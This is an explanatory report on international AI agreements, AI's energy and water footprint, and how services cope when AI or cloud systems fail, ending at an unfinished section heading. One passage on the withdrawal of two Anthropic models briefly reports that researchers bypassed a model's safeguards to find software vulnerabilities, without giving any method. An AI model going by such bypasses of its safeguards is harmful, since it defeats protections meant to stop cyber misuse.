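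Negotiators had settled the wording of the resilience section by 10 February, but the drafting record does not show who asked for it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials sent to national delegations that day, already contains the section exactly as it appears in the final text. Nolan reports that the final text came out on a Saturday evening, a day later than widely expected. Despite the delay, the rest of the text differs from the draft only in small corrections and the list of endorsers.

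Other things had changed besides the vocabulary. Brookings suggests that the US may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it rejects formal global rules. That is probably right, but the Paris statement was also voluntary, so that openness alone cannot explain why the US signed one statement and not the other.

The UN is a better candidate. In Paris, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. The New Delhi text mentions neither, does not contain the word "governance", and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. Kratsios said that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI and named the UN dialogue as one of the forums that he said maintain an atmosphere of fear, so an American delegation could hardly have endorsed the dialogue that week.

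The US also had commercial and strategic reasons to sign. It used the summit to promote exports of American AI, and India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would have made both more awkward.

The theory explains the UK's decision to sign poorly. British ministers had been willing to sign on sustainability in Paris, so they did not need a more neutral word for it. Their stated objections were about governance and national security, and the New Delhi text has less on governance than the Paris text and only general remarks on security. By the standard in Twycross's letter, the UK should have refused again. Perhaps it found signing alongside the United States easier than staying out alone.

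Leaving out the contested words and the UN very probably helped the US to agree. The double meaning of "resilience" probably mattered less, because the first sentence of that section makes clear that it is about energy and resources, not hospital drills. But the word is a heading that governments with opposite policies can accept, whether they want many more power stations for data centres or want data centres to use less power.

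American policy since then fits this reading. In November 2026 the US and India joined other partners in a pact to protect critical minerals, chip design and energy networks for AI and to reduce reliance on concentrated markets (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). These aims amount to infrastructure resilience, even if the pact describes them differently. The US is evidently willing to cooperate on AI's energy supply if the purpose is to secure that supply.

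### Agreements outside the summits

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, a resolution on civilian AI. Most of it is about using AI for sustainable development, in its economic, social and environmental dimensions, but some clauses would help a society cope with failures. The resolution encouraged ways for users and third parties to report incidents after deployment, investment in physical security, and human oversight, which could include "human decision-making alternatives" to automated decisions. These alternatives are the closest thing to a fallback in the main voluntary texts, although they were meant to protect people's rights, not to keep services running. In July 2024, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI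 capacity.

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, promising to invest in resilient digital infrastructure, by which they mainly meant networks that reach remote areas, and to promote sustainability over the life cycle of digital technologies. The compact also led to the UN dialogue that Kratsios criticised. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the scientific panel's first assessment on the agenda. According to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), the next session will be in New York in May 2027.

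Governments adopted the oldest of these texts, the principles in OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, in 2019 and updated them in 2024. One principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, including under foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The update added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It also added environmental sustainability to the aims of trustworthy AI.

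In their Hiroshima Process principles (2023), the G7 countries ask organisations that develop advanced AI to watch for incidents and misuse after release, share what they learn with governments and each other, and protect their models and servers. The principles mention climate only as a problem that AI could help to solve. They don't use the word "resilience", but incident reports are more useful for recovery than most of what governments have signed under that name. Companies can report on how they follow the accompanying voluntary code of conduct through an OECD framework. ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Canadian government guide, confirms that this framework is also voluntary.

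China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is one government's proposal and has no signatories, but it is more specific about resources than any summit declaration. China proposed that countries jointly write standards for the energy and water efficiency of AI, and that they promote low-power chips and efficient algorithms. The New Delhi signatories, including China, only underscored the importance of energy efficiency.

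| Voluntary text | Who endorsed it | On resilience or recovery | On sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, updated 2024 | OECD members and other adherents | People can override, repair or decommission a harmful system | An aim of trustworthy AI |
| G7 Hiroshima principles, October 2023 | G7 | Developers monitor and report incidents | AI should help with the climate crisis |
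| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the summit; New Zealand joined later | Nothing explicit | Development and growth only |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | UN members, by consensus | Incident reports; human alternatives to automated decisions | Economic, social and environmental development |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Paired with sustainability, without a definition | Energy and resource use, efficient chips |
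| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members | Networks that reach remote areas | Resource use over the technology's life cycle |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 states, the EU and other bodies | Nothing explicit | AI and energy; an observatory |
| Chinese action plan, July 2025 | China only | Not a theme of its section on energy | Joint energy and water standards |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Energy, infrastructure and natural resources | The word is missing; energy efficiency stands in for it |

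### What is binding

Two texts have legal force or can acquire it. The first is the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the US signed it within days. It cannot enter into force until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

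The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is mostly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its most relevant article, on reliability, requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures could include requirements for quality and security. States have wide discretion over what to do, and the article does not require them to prepare for a major AI failure.

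The EU's AI Act is more concrete. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for sorting emergency calls and for some safety functions in critical infrastructure. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or their surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy (spare components or systems), which can include backup or fail-safe plans. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

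This is resilience in the engineering sense, with no mention of growth. The Act is much weaker on sustainability. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, but sets no limit on it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 15 already applies to a particular system depends on the outcome of that proposal.

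Even if applied in full, Article 15 would cover only part of the ambulance example. It binds the company that provides the model for sorting calls, and that company "may" use backup plans but doesn't have to. Under another article, the ambulance service must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. The AI Act does not require the service's dispatchers to know how to sort calls by hand that night, so any such duty has to come from other laws on emergency services and critical infrastructure.

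## Why do AI safety agreements cover energy and water?

AI safety agreements cover energy and water partly because AI uses growing amounts of both, and partly because a shortage of either can cause failures. A data centre stops working without power, and it can make a town's supply less reliable if it draws too much. These subjects also give governments that do not build leading AI models something to negotiate about. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so the concern is mostly about how fast they are growing and how they affect the areas around them.

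### How much AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, produces the main global estimates. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expected them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook* in November put the 2030 figure at about 1,000 TWh. That forecast comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' existing and proposed policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

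The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's playbook for the New Delhi summit gives the IEA's April 2025 forecast of 945 TWh. That is about 5% below the newest figure, a small gap compared with the range of possible outcomes. In the IEA's highest 2025 scenario, consumption triples between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh.

Much of this electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as storage and websites, so the IEA also counts "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips. Their consumption rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies about 150 TWh in 2025, or just under a third of data-centre electricity, rising to about half in 2030. However, the boundary between AI and ordinary computing is unclear. The working group puts AI's share of data-centre electricity in 2024 at 5 to 15%, while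 the IEA's growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used nearly a quarter.

Even the figures for past years are mostly estimates. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the total, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's part from data on its water use. For the worldwide figure, the IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship.

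Data centres' emissions depend on the local power supply as well as on demand. Kitson reports that the IEA expects their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%. In 2030, natural gas would supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the US, and renewables would supply about 70% in the EU. Coal would supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. The working group expected data centres' share of global emissions to grow from 0.5% to between 1.0% and 1.4% by 2030. This now looks high, since a 70% rise would take the share only to about 0.85% if global emissions stayed flat.

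Water figures are much less reliable. The working group forecasts that AI-focused data centres will use 1,068 billion litres in 2028, 11 times as much as in 2024, and says a typical large AI site with a capacity of 100 megawatts uses 280 million litres a year. At that rate, 1,068 billion litres would supply about 380 gigawatts (380,000 megawatts) of data centres, but the working group expects data centres of all kinds to total only 163 gigawatts worldwide in 2030.

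Hot climates could explain some of the difference. The median data centre in Singapore uses 2.2 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a 100 MW computing load running all year would need about 1.9 billion litres, nearly seven times the "typical" amount. Forecasts based on the same growth in AI could therefore differ widely on its water use.

| | Estimate for a past year | Forecast |
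|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres | 415 TWh (2024); 485 TWh (2025) | 950 to 1,000 TWh (2030) |
| Electricity, AI-focused data centres | About 150 TWh (2025) | 465 TWh (2030) |
| Carbon dioxide, all data centres | About 0.5% of global emissions | 70% higher by 2030; about 350 million tonnes in 2035 |
| Water, AI-focused data centres | 95 billion litres (2024) | 1,068 billion litres (2028), very uncertain |

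### How a shortage becomes a failure

Companies usually choose sites with fast connections, nearby customers and reliable power, so data centres tend to cluster around cities. The working group reports that data centres use as much as 10 to 20% of the electricity in some rich countries, and that 43% of them worldwide are in areas of high water stress or worse. In a hot, dry summer, all the data centres in a cluster need the most cooling when households turn on their air conditioning and rivers run low. Services that rent from competing companies may then lose capacity at the same time, which is a common-cause failure.

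Grids also grow much more slowly than data centres. A company can plan and build a very large data centre in six months to three years, but the transmission lines to bring it wind or solar power can take a decade or more. The IEA found that projects in many places wait five to ten years for a grid connection. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a gas turbine about five.

In Texas, the queue of large electricity users waiting to connect grew from 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it data centres, to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state has never used more than 85 GW at one time. In the UK, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

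Developers will never build many of these projects, and they often request a larger connection than they need at first. If grid companies build for the whole queue, customers may pay for lines and power stations that nobody uses, but if they build for too little of it, there may be a shortage.

Some American developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from natural gas, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA calculated that a reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand, or 130 to 170 MW for a 100 MW data centre. These sites are less exposed to grid power cuts but more exposed to gas shortages. AI data centres also need batteries, because their servers' demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of capacity within a second.

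The working group blames some of the reliance on fossil fuels on AI's need for power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. A model that sorts emergency calls may well need this, but a developer can pause a training run, and several of the working group's own proposals assume that some AI work can wait. Treating all AI work as urgent therefore makes clean power look less adequate than it is.

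Competition between data centres and essential services matters most where electricity is already scarce, for example where a poorer country's grid can reliably supply either a new data centre or the clinics in the surrounding district, but not both. For countries with plenty of capital but too little clean power, the working group proposes tiers of access. Critical services would get reliable power first, AI companies would reduce their demand when the grid was under strain, and non-urgent training would have limited access at peak times. This is probably the playbook's most useful measure for preventing harm outside the AI industry, because it settles who loses power first before an emergency happens.

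Eco-Business reports growing opposition to data centres from residents concerned about electricity prices and water. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. According to the agency, the effect of data centres on electricity prices depends on the grid. A large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of a grid with spare capacity. Where supply is tight, new demand may require new power stations, and the cost of building them can raise prices.

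### The playbook's measures

The working group lists 24 measures, the first of which is to check whether a task needs AI of a particular size. The group says small models for specific tasks are 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than oversized general-purpose ones, and it cites UNESCO research that they can cut energy use by up to 90%. Developers can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, a student version of Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster but keeps 97% of the original's accuracy. However, BERT was tiny by today's standards, and a small model that classifies text cannot replace an agent that writes software.

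Some small models also improve resilience. PlantVillage's Nuru app diagnoses crop diseases on a farmer's phone without an internet connection, so it keeps working when a data centre or mobile mast fails. The same design choice saves energy and makes the app more independent, which is unusual among the 24 measures.

Operators can save energy without changing the model. For example, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory limited the power that chips could draw, which reduced energy use by 12 to 15% but made the work take about 3% longer. This tradeoff is well worth making for a training run, but less attractive for a service that has to answer immediately.

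Operators can also move work to a time or place with more clean power. Google already delays some jobs, such as processing YouTube videos, until the grid is cleaner or under less strain. Ember's *Data centres for grids* finds that such flexibility could reduce stress on grids and the need for new grid investment. A data centre can have the same effect by switching to batteries or its own generators, although the climate benefit is doubtful if the generators burn diesel.

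Building data centres near clean power reduces the need for new transmission lines. Finland's national roadmap favours data centres close to power stations, and the Brazilian company Scala is building a campus of about 4.75 GW near plentiful renewable energy. The working group also recommends avoiding places that are short of water. These criteria help save resources, but they can make AI systems less resilient. If every company builds in the same windy region, a single storm or broken transmission line could affect all of them.

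Contracts for clean power vary in how much they achieve. A company can buy certificates for solar power generated at noon and use them to offset electricity from gas at midnight. The working group also describes a stricter method, in which the company matches its consumption each hour with carbon-free power from the same grid. Hourly matching is harder, but it gives the grid operator much more evidence of whether clean power can keep the site running.

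### Why efficiency may not reduce the footprint

The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

$$\text{PUE}=\frac{\text{total energy used by the data centre}}{\text{energy used by its computing equipment}}$$

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to computing. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* puts the share used by cooling and similar equipment at 7 to 30%, depending on the site's efficiency. If the rest goes to computing, the PUE is between about 1.08 and 1.43.

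Suppose a data centre has a computing load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.5. It draws 150 MW in total, of which 50 MW is overhead. Better cooling lowers the PUE to 1.2 and the total to 120 MW. If the operator then doubles the computing load to 200 MW at the same PUE, the total rises to 240 MW, which is 60% more than at the start even though the site is more efficient.

In this example, a 25% increase in computing cancels the whole saving, because 125 MW × 1.2 = 150 MW. Further improvements in cooling could not offset the doubling, because PUE cannot fall below 1, so 200 MW of computing always needs at least 200 MW. The working group states that liquid cooling can improve PUE by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, but for the same reason this can apply only to wasteful sites. A data centre that started at a PUE of 1.5 would have to eliminate its overhead entirely to improve by a factor of 1.5.

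PUE also leaves out the efficiency of the computing. If new chips do the same work with 80 MW instead of 100 MW, and the overhead stays at 20 MW, the total falls from 120 to 100 MW. But the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.25, which is worse, so a regulator who looked only at PUE would rate the operator lower despite the savings.

A separate measure, water usage effectiveness, compares water use with computing energy. Evaporative cooling can save electricity but consumes water, so a site can improve its PUE while straining a dry region's water supply. Microsoft is testing a closed system that circulates the same water and needs no fresh supply for cooling.

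AI's recent history resembles the example of the doubled load. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. It calculated that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But people are also turning to video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Cheaper AI probably encourages these uses, an effect economists call rebound.

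Efficiency is worthwhile because the same growth in AI would need far more energy without it. But an agreement that promises only "energy-efficient AI", as the New Delhi declaration does, does not limit total energy use.

### Four types of country

The working group accepts that the same advice will not suit every country. It sorts countries by their supply of clean, reliable power and by other resources, such as capital, skilled workers, land and water.

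| Type | Clean, reliable power | Other resources | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Energy Accelerators | Limited | Strong | Use demand from AI to help finance clean power and better grids; connect new sites in phases |
| AI Scalers | Strong | Strong | Expand AI in step with clean power, where the grid has room |
| Clean Power Players | Abundant | Limited | Host data centres for foreign customers in return for jobs, training and other local benefits |
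| AI Foundation Builders | Limited | Limited | Start with small models and useful services; build up skills and power supply over time |

These types are only a rough guide, but they help identify risks. An AI-Energy Accelerator may meet urgent demand by building gas or coal plants that it then cannot afford to abandon. A Clean Power Player may commit electricity and land to a foreign company under a long contract and later need them itself.

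AI Foundation Builders face the risk closest to the concerns about control that Arthur Mensch of Mistral raised in New Delhi. A country that relies on outside providers avoids the cost of data centres but has less control over prices and over whether the service continues. It could have a small energy footprint at home while its clinics depended on AI services that an outside company could cut off.

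### Who has to report what

The EU has separate reporting rules for AI models and data centres. The AI Act requires documentation of each general-purpose model's energy consumption. Another scheme, which the working group summarises, requires operators of data centres with a capacity above 500 kilowatts to disclose energy use, efficiency, water consumption and reuse of waste heat every year.

These rules don't produce a total for AI's energy and water use. A data centre may run dozens of models alongside ordinary computing, and a popular model may run in dozens of data centres, some outside the EU. To find the footprint of one AI service, a regulator would also need to know how much of each data centre's computing the service accounts for.

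Some national rules go further than disclosure. Germany's Energy Efficiency Law of 2023 requires data centres to meet efficiency thresholds, use entirely renewable electricity and provide for the reuse of waste heat. France has set a PUE target of 1.20 in 2030 for sites with more than 10,000 square metres of computer rooms. Both laws would reward the better cooling in the example above, but a PUE target would not prevent the computing load from doubling.

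Work on common methods is at an earlier stage. In 2024 France published a general framework for "frugal AI", which includes a method for assessing AI's environmental impact. The working group favours standard ways to report energy and emissions across countries, but wants them to be non-binding. The IEA wants better disclosure because grid planners cannot prepare for demand they don't know about. Companies' figures would help planners judge how much of the demand in a queue like the one in Texas is real.

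### Did sustainability displace safety?

Critics of the summits argue that environmental and development aims have pushed out catastrophic risk. Mark Brakel's complaint about the New Delhi outcome and the UK's national security objection to the Paris statement fit this view, though neither Brakel nor the UK specifically blamed energy or water. But ministers have limited time at a summit, and a national regulator can deal with a data centre's water use, whereas no country can manage a loss of control over AI on its own.

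The defenders include Singh and colleagues, researchers at the think tank Carnegie India. They argue that development and wider access to AI are legitimate aims for international cooperation in themselves and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. They also consider AI's energy demands especially important for countries with weak infrastructure. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, similarly warns in his foreword to the playbook that the growth of AI could create new constraints on development.

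The defenders can also point out that more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi, far more than endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. A government with no AI developers of its own may see little reason to attend a meeting about testing other countries' models, but it has to decide whether to give scarce electricity to a data centre.

In Seoul, leaders added environmental sustainability to the text and still referred to AI safety almost as often as before. In New Delhi, the words "safety" and "sustainable" both disappeared. American hostility to both subjects explains this pattern better than the idea that one displaced the other.

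The critics have better evidence in how the summits used their time. Bletchley was mainly about the risks of the most capable models. In New Delhi, only one of seven working groups was on "Safe and Trusted AI". Energy was only one of the subjects that took time from safety, along with skills, inclusion, science and access to computing.

About 80% of data-centre capacity is in advanced economies, so most of the present strain on resources is there. In some South-East Asian countries, data centres used less than 1% of electricity in 2024. But poorer countries have less to spare, and a single large site can cause serious problems for a weak local grid. The claim that resource use matters most to poorer countries is therefore only partly right.

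Some information is also useful for both energy policy and safety policy. The working group suggests a public register of data centres with climate data, and recommends that Clean Power Players record each site's location, capacity and plans for expansion. A water company could use such a register to prepare for a drought, and a government worried about dangerous models could use it to find where developers have enough computing power to train them.

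## What happens to services that rely on AI when it stops working?

When an AI system stops working, the services that rely on it may also stop, slow down or switch to a substitute. Which of these happens depends mostly on what the services' managers arranged beforehand. In 2025 and 2026, a software bug, drone strikes and a government order each cut many users off from cloud or AI services, and a power-line fault in Virginia caused data centres drawing thousands of megawatts to disconnect from the grid at the same time. Backups often helped less than their owners expected because the same event disabled them too.

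### How dependence builds up

Organisations usually come to depend on AI without deciding to. For example, a clinic buys an AI assistant to draft its letters, which saves enough time that the clinic doesn't replace a secretary who retires. Later it uses the spare time to book more patients. Each decision is sensible, but after a few years the clinic can't get through a normal day without the assistant.

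Staff can also lose the skills they would need in an outage. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the change took only months. A hospital that expects its staff to take over from AI should check that they can still do the work without it.

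AI services depend on fewer suppliers further down the supply chain. A handful of companies develop the leading models, and most customers reach them through even fewer large cloud providers. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official figures that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the US and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own, but they rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's.

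Rival suppliers may also run the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, regardless of whose cloud or office they were in.

### Four disruptions

#### A bug at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage of about fourteen and a half hours in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. A program applies a new list of addresses whenever servers are added or removed. AWS runs three copies of this program in separate groups of data centres so the others can keep working if one fails.

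That night, one copy was applying an old list unusually slowly. A second copy applied a newer list and began to delete outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, because it had checked only at the start whether its list was current. The second copy deleted the old list, which left the database with no addresses. None of the three copies could repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

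The three copies would have helped if a fire or power cut had hit one site, but they all shared this bug, which could occur only because several copies were running at once.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but full recovery took about twelve more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to re-register them all at once. The backlog grew until registrations expired before they could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service, and engineers had to switch off that safeguard to restore capacity.

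Applications whose servers were already running did much better than those that had to start new ones. Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could use them, but many others had no such option. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down.

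#### Drone strikes in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back each other up. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers could therefore lose service even if they had taken the standard precaution of spreading their systems across several local zones. Three large banks reported serious outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down.

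AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move them out of the Middle East. Some could not legally do this, because government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian writes that these customers had to wait for the local sites to come back.

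#### Data centres leaving the grid

On 22 July 2026, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused many data centres to switch from the grid to backup power. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the drop in grid demand at 3.8 gigawatts (GW), the largest such drop in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts it at roughly 3 GW. Either amount is comparable to the output of several large nuclear reactors.

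If the backup power worked, users of these data centres noticed nothing, but everybody else on the grid was at risk. When demand suddenly drops, power stations briefly produce more electricity than customers are using, and the grid's frequency rises, as it did that day. If frequency or voltage moves too far from its normal level, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which can cause a blackout.

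The data centres left the grid together because their equipment reacts to voltage dips in similar ways. In an earlier incident, when more than 1 GW moved to backup power without causing an outage, the sites switched partly to protect their cooling equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. When hundreds of sites take the same precaution, they can make the grid less resilient even though each site is better protected.

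Latitude Media reports that planning studies failed to predict many of these losses, and that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued a rare alert at its most urgent level. The main remedy is a "ride-through" standard, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

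#### The withdrawal of two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it, under export controls, to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

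The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Whichever account was right, users lost the service even though the models were working and nobody had attacked Anthropic's servers.

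Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis is plausible but uncertain. The government can clearly control exports of a model's weights, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. It is far from clear that such remote use counts as an export.

The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, Nolan reports. The loss was probably less serious than it sounds, because Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier and few hospitals could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that evening that the company's older models were still available, so customers could usually go back to what they had been using the week before. An order issued a year after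 release, or one that covered all of a developer's models, would have done much more damage.

Customers still have little basis for predicting the next order. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models before release. The Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" after the export controls. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the things still unclear.

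### How much does a second provider help?

Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to sort emergency calls, and the model's provider is up 99% of the time. The model is then down for 1% of the year's 8,760 hours, or 87.6 hours. If the service adds a second, equally reliable provider and the two fail independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 0.9 hours a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, such as a fault in a cloud region that both of them rent. Let *u* be the fraction of time that each provider is down, and *β* the part of that downtime with a shared cause. The fraction of time when both are down is roughly:

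$$U_{\text{both}}\approx \beta u+\bigl((1-\beta)u\bigr)^2$$

With *u* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 9.5 hours a year. That is far less than 87.6 hours, but more than ten times the figure for independent providers. The shared cause accounts for almost 8.8 of the 9.5 hours.

| Hours a year with no provider working | No shared causes | A tenth of downtime shared by all |
|---|---|---|
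| One provider | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Two providers | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Three providers | 0.01 | 8.8 |

A third provider would reduce the ambulance service's downtime by only about 42 minutes a year if the shared cause affected all three. Halving the downtime from the shared cause would reduce it by more than four hours a year, without a third contract. A manager with two suppliers should therefore usually look for what the two have in common before paying for another.

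A shared cause of failure is easy to overlook. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all sold access to Fable 5, so a customer who had arranged to buy it from all three would have lost all three in June, making *β* 1 for that event.

The formula also assumes the ambulance service can switch instantly. If the first provider's downtime is spread over 20 outages a year and each switch takes half an hour, the service is without AI for 10 hours a year while switching, which is longer than the time when both providers are down. The second provider also needs enough spare computing capacity to serve everyone who switches to it at once. During the AWS outage, some customers saw more errors because too little healthy equipment remained to handle their traffic.

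*β* is very hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. Two providers might go three years without failing together and then both lose service for a week. The June withdrawal lasted about 440 hours, as much downtime as a provider with 99% uptime would normally have in five years. No one could have predicted it from a record of past outages.

### What preparation costs

#### Fallbacks and drills

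A tested fallback is the most general protection because it works whether a bug, a drone attack or a government order caused the outage. For the ambulance service, this could be a printed list of questions and dispatchers who know how to use it. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. If the service tests the fallback by working without AI one day in 20, it loses about a twentieth of the time that AI saves. It also has to employ enough people to handle the slower method, which is harder to justify in a budget if it bought the AI to reduce staff.

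Drills also need to cover the return to normal. Most of AWS's fourteen-hour outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault, and the company has since promised to test the recovery process that failed. An ambulance service could have a similar problem if dispatchers wrote down hundreds of calls on paper and then all tried to enter them when the system came back.

#### Portability and exit plans

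An exit plan sets out how an organisation would leave a supplier, and portability is how easily it could take its data and software elsewhere. Switching AI suppliers is harder than switching ordinary cloud storage because instructions that worked reliably with the old model may not work with a different one, so the customer has to test everything again. A clinic can prepare by keeping its instructions and a set of test cases in a form that any model can use, and running the tests on an alternative every few months.

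A legal right to switch providers helps less when service is cut off suddenly. The EU's Data Act caps the notice cloud customers must give before leaving at two months, and the transition that follows should normally take no more than 30 days. This protects customers from providers that make leaving slow or expensive. But in June the models became unavailable within hours and returned in under three weeks, so a customer who gave two months' notice on the first day would still have been in the notice period when service returned.

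Managers also have to know what they depend on. Anthropic has announced that the IT services company DXC will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines use. An airline that has no contract with Anthropic could therefore lose part of its service when Claude fails.

#### Several suppliers

Some large companies already use AI models from several providers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses Chinese, American and European models, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. Siemens can afford the extra contracts, security reviews and tests more easily than a clinic can. Small organisations might do better to share the work. For example, a health ministry could test two or three models on behalf of every clinic.

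#### Open-weight backups

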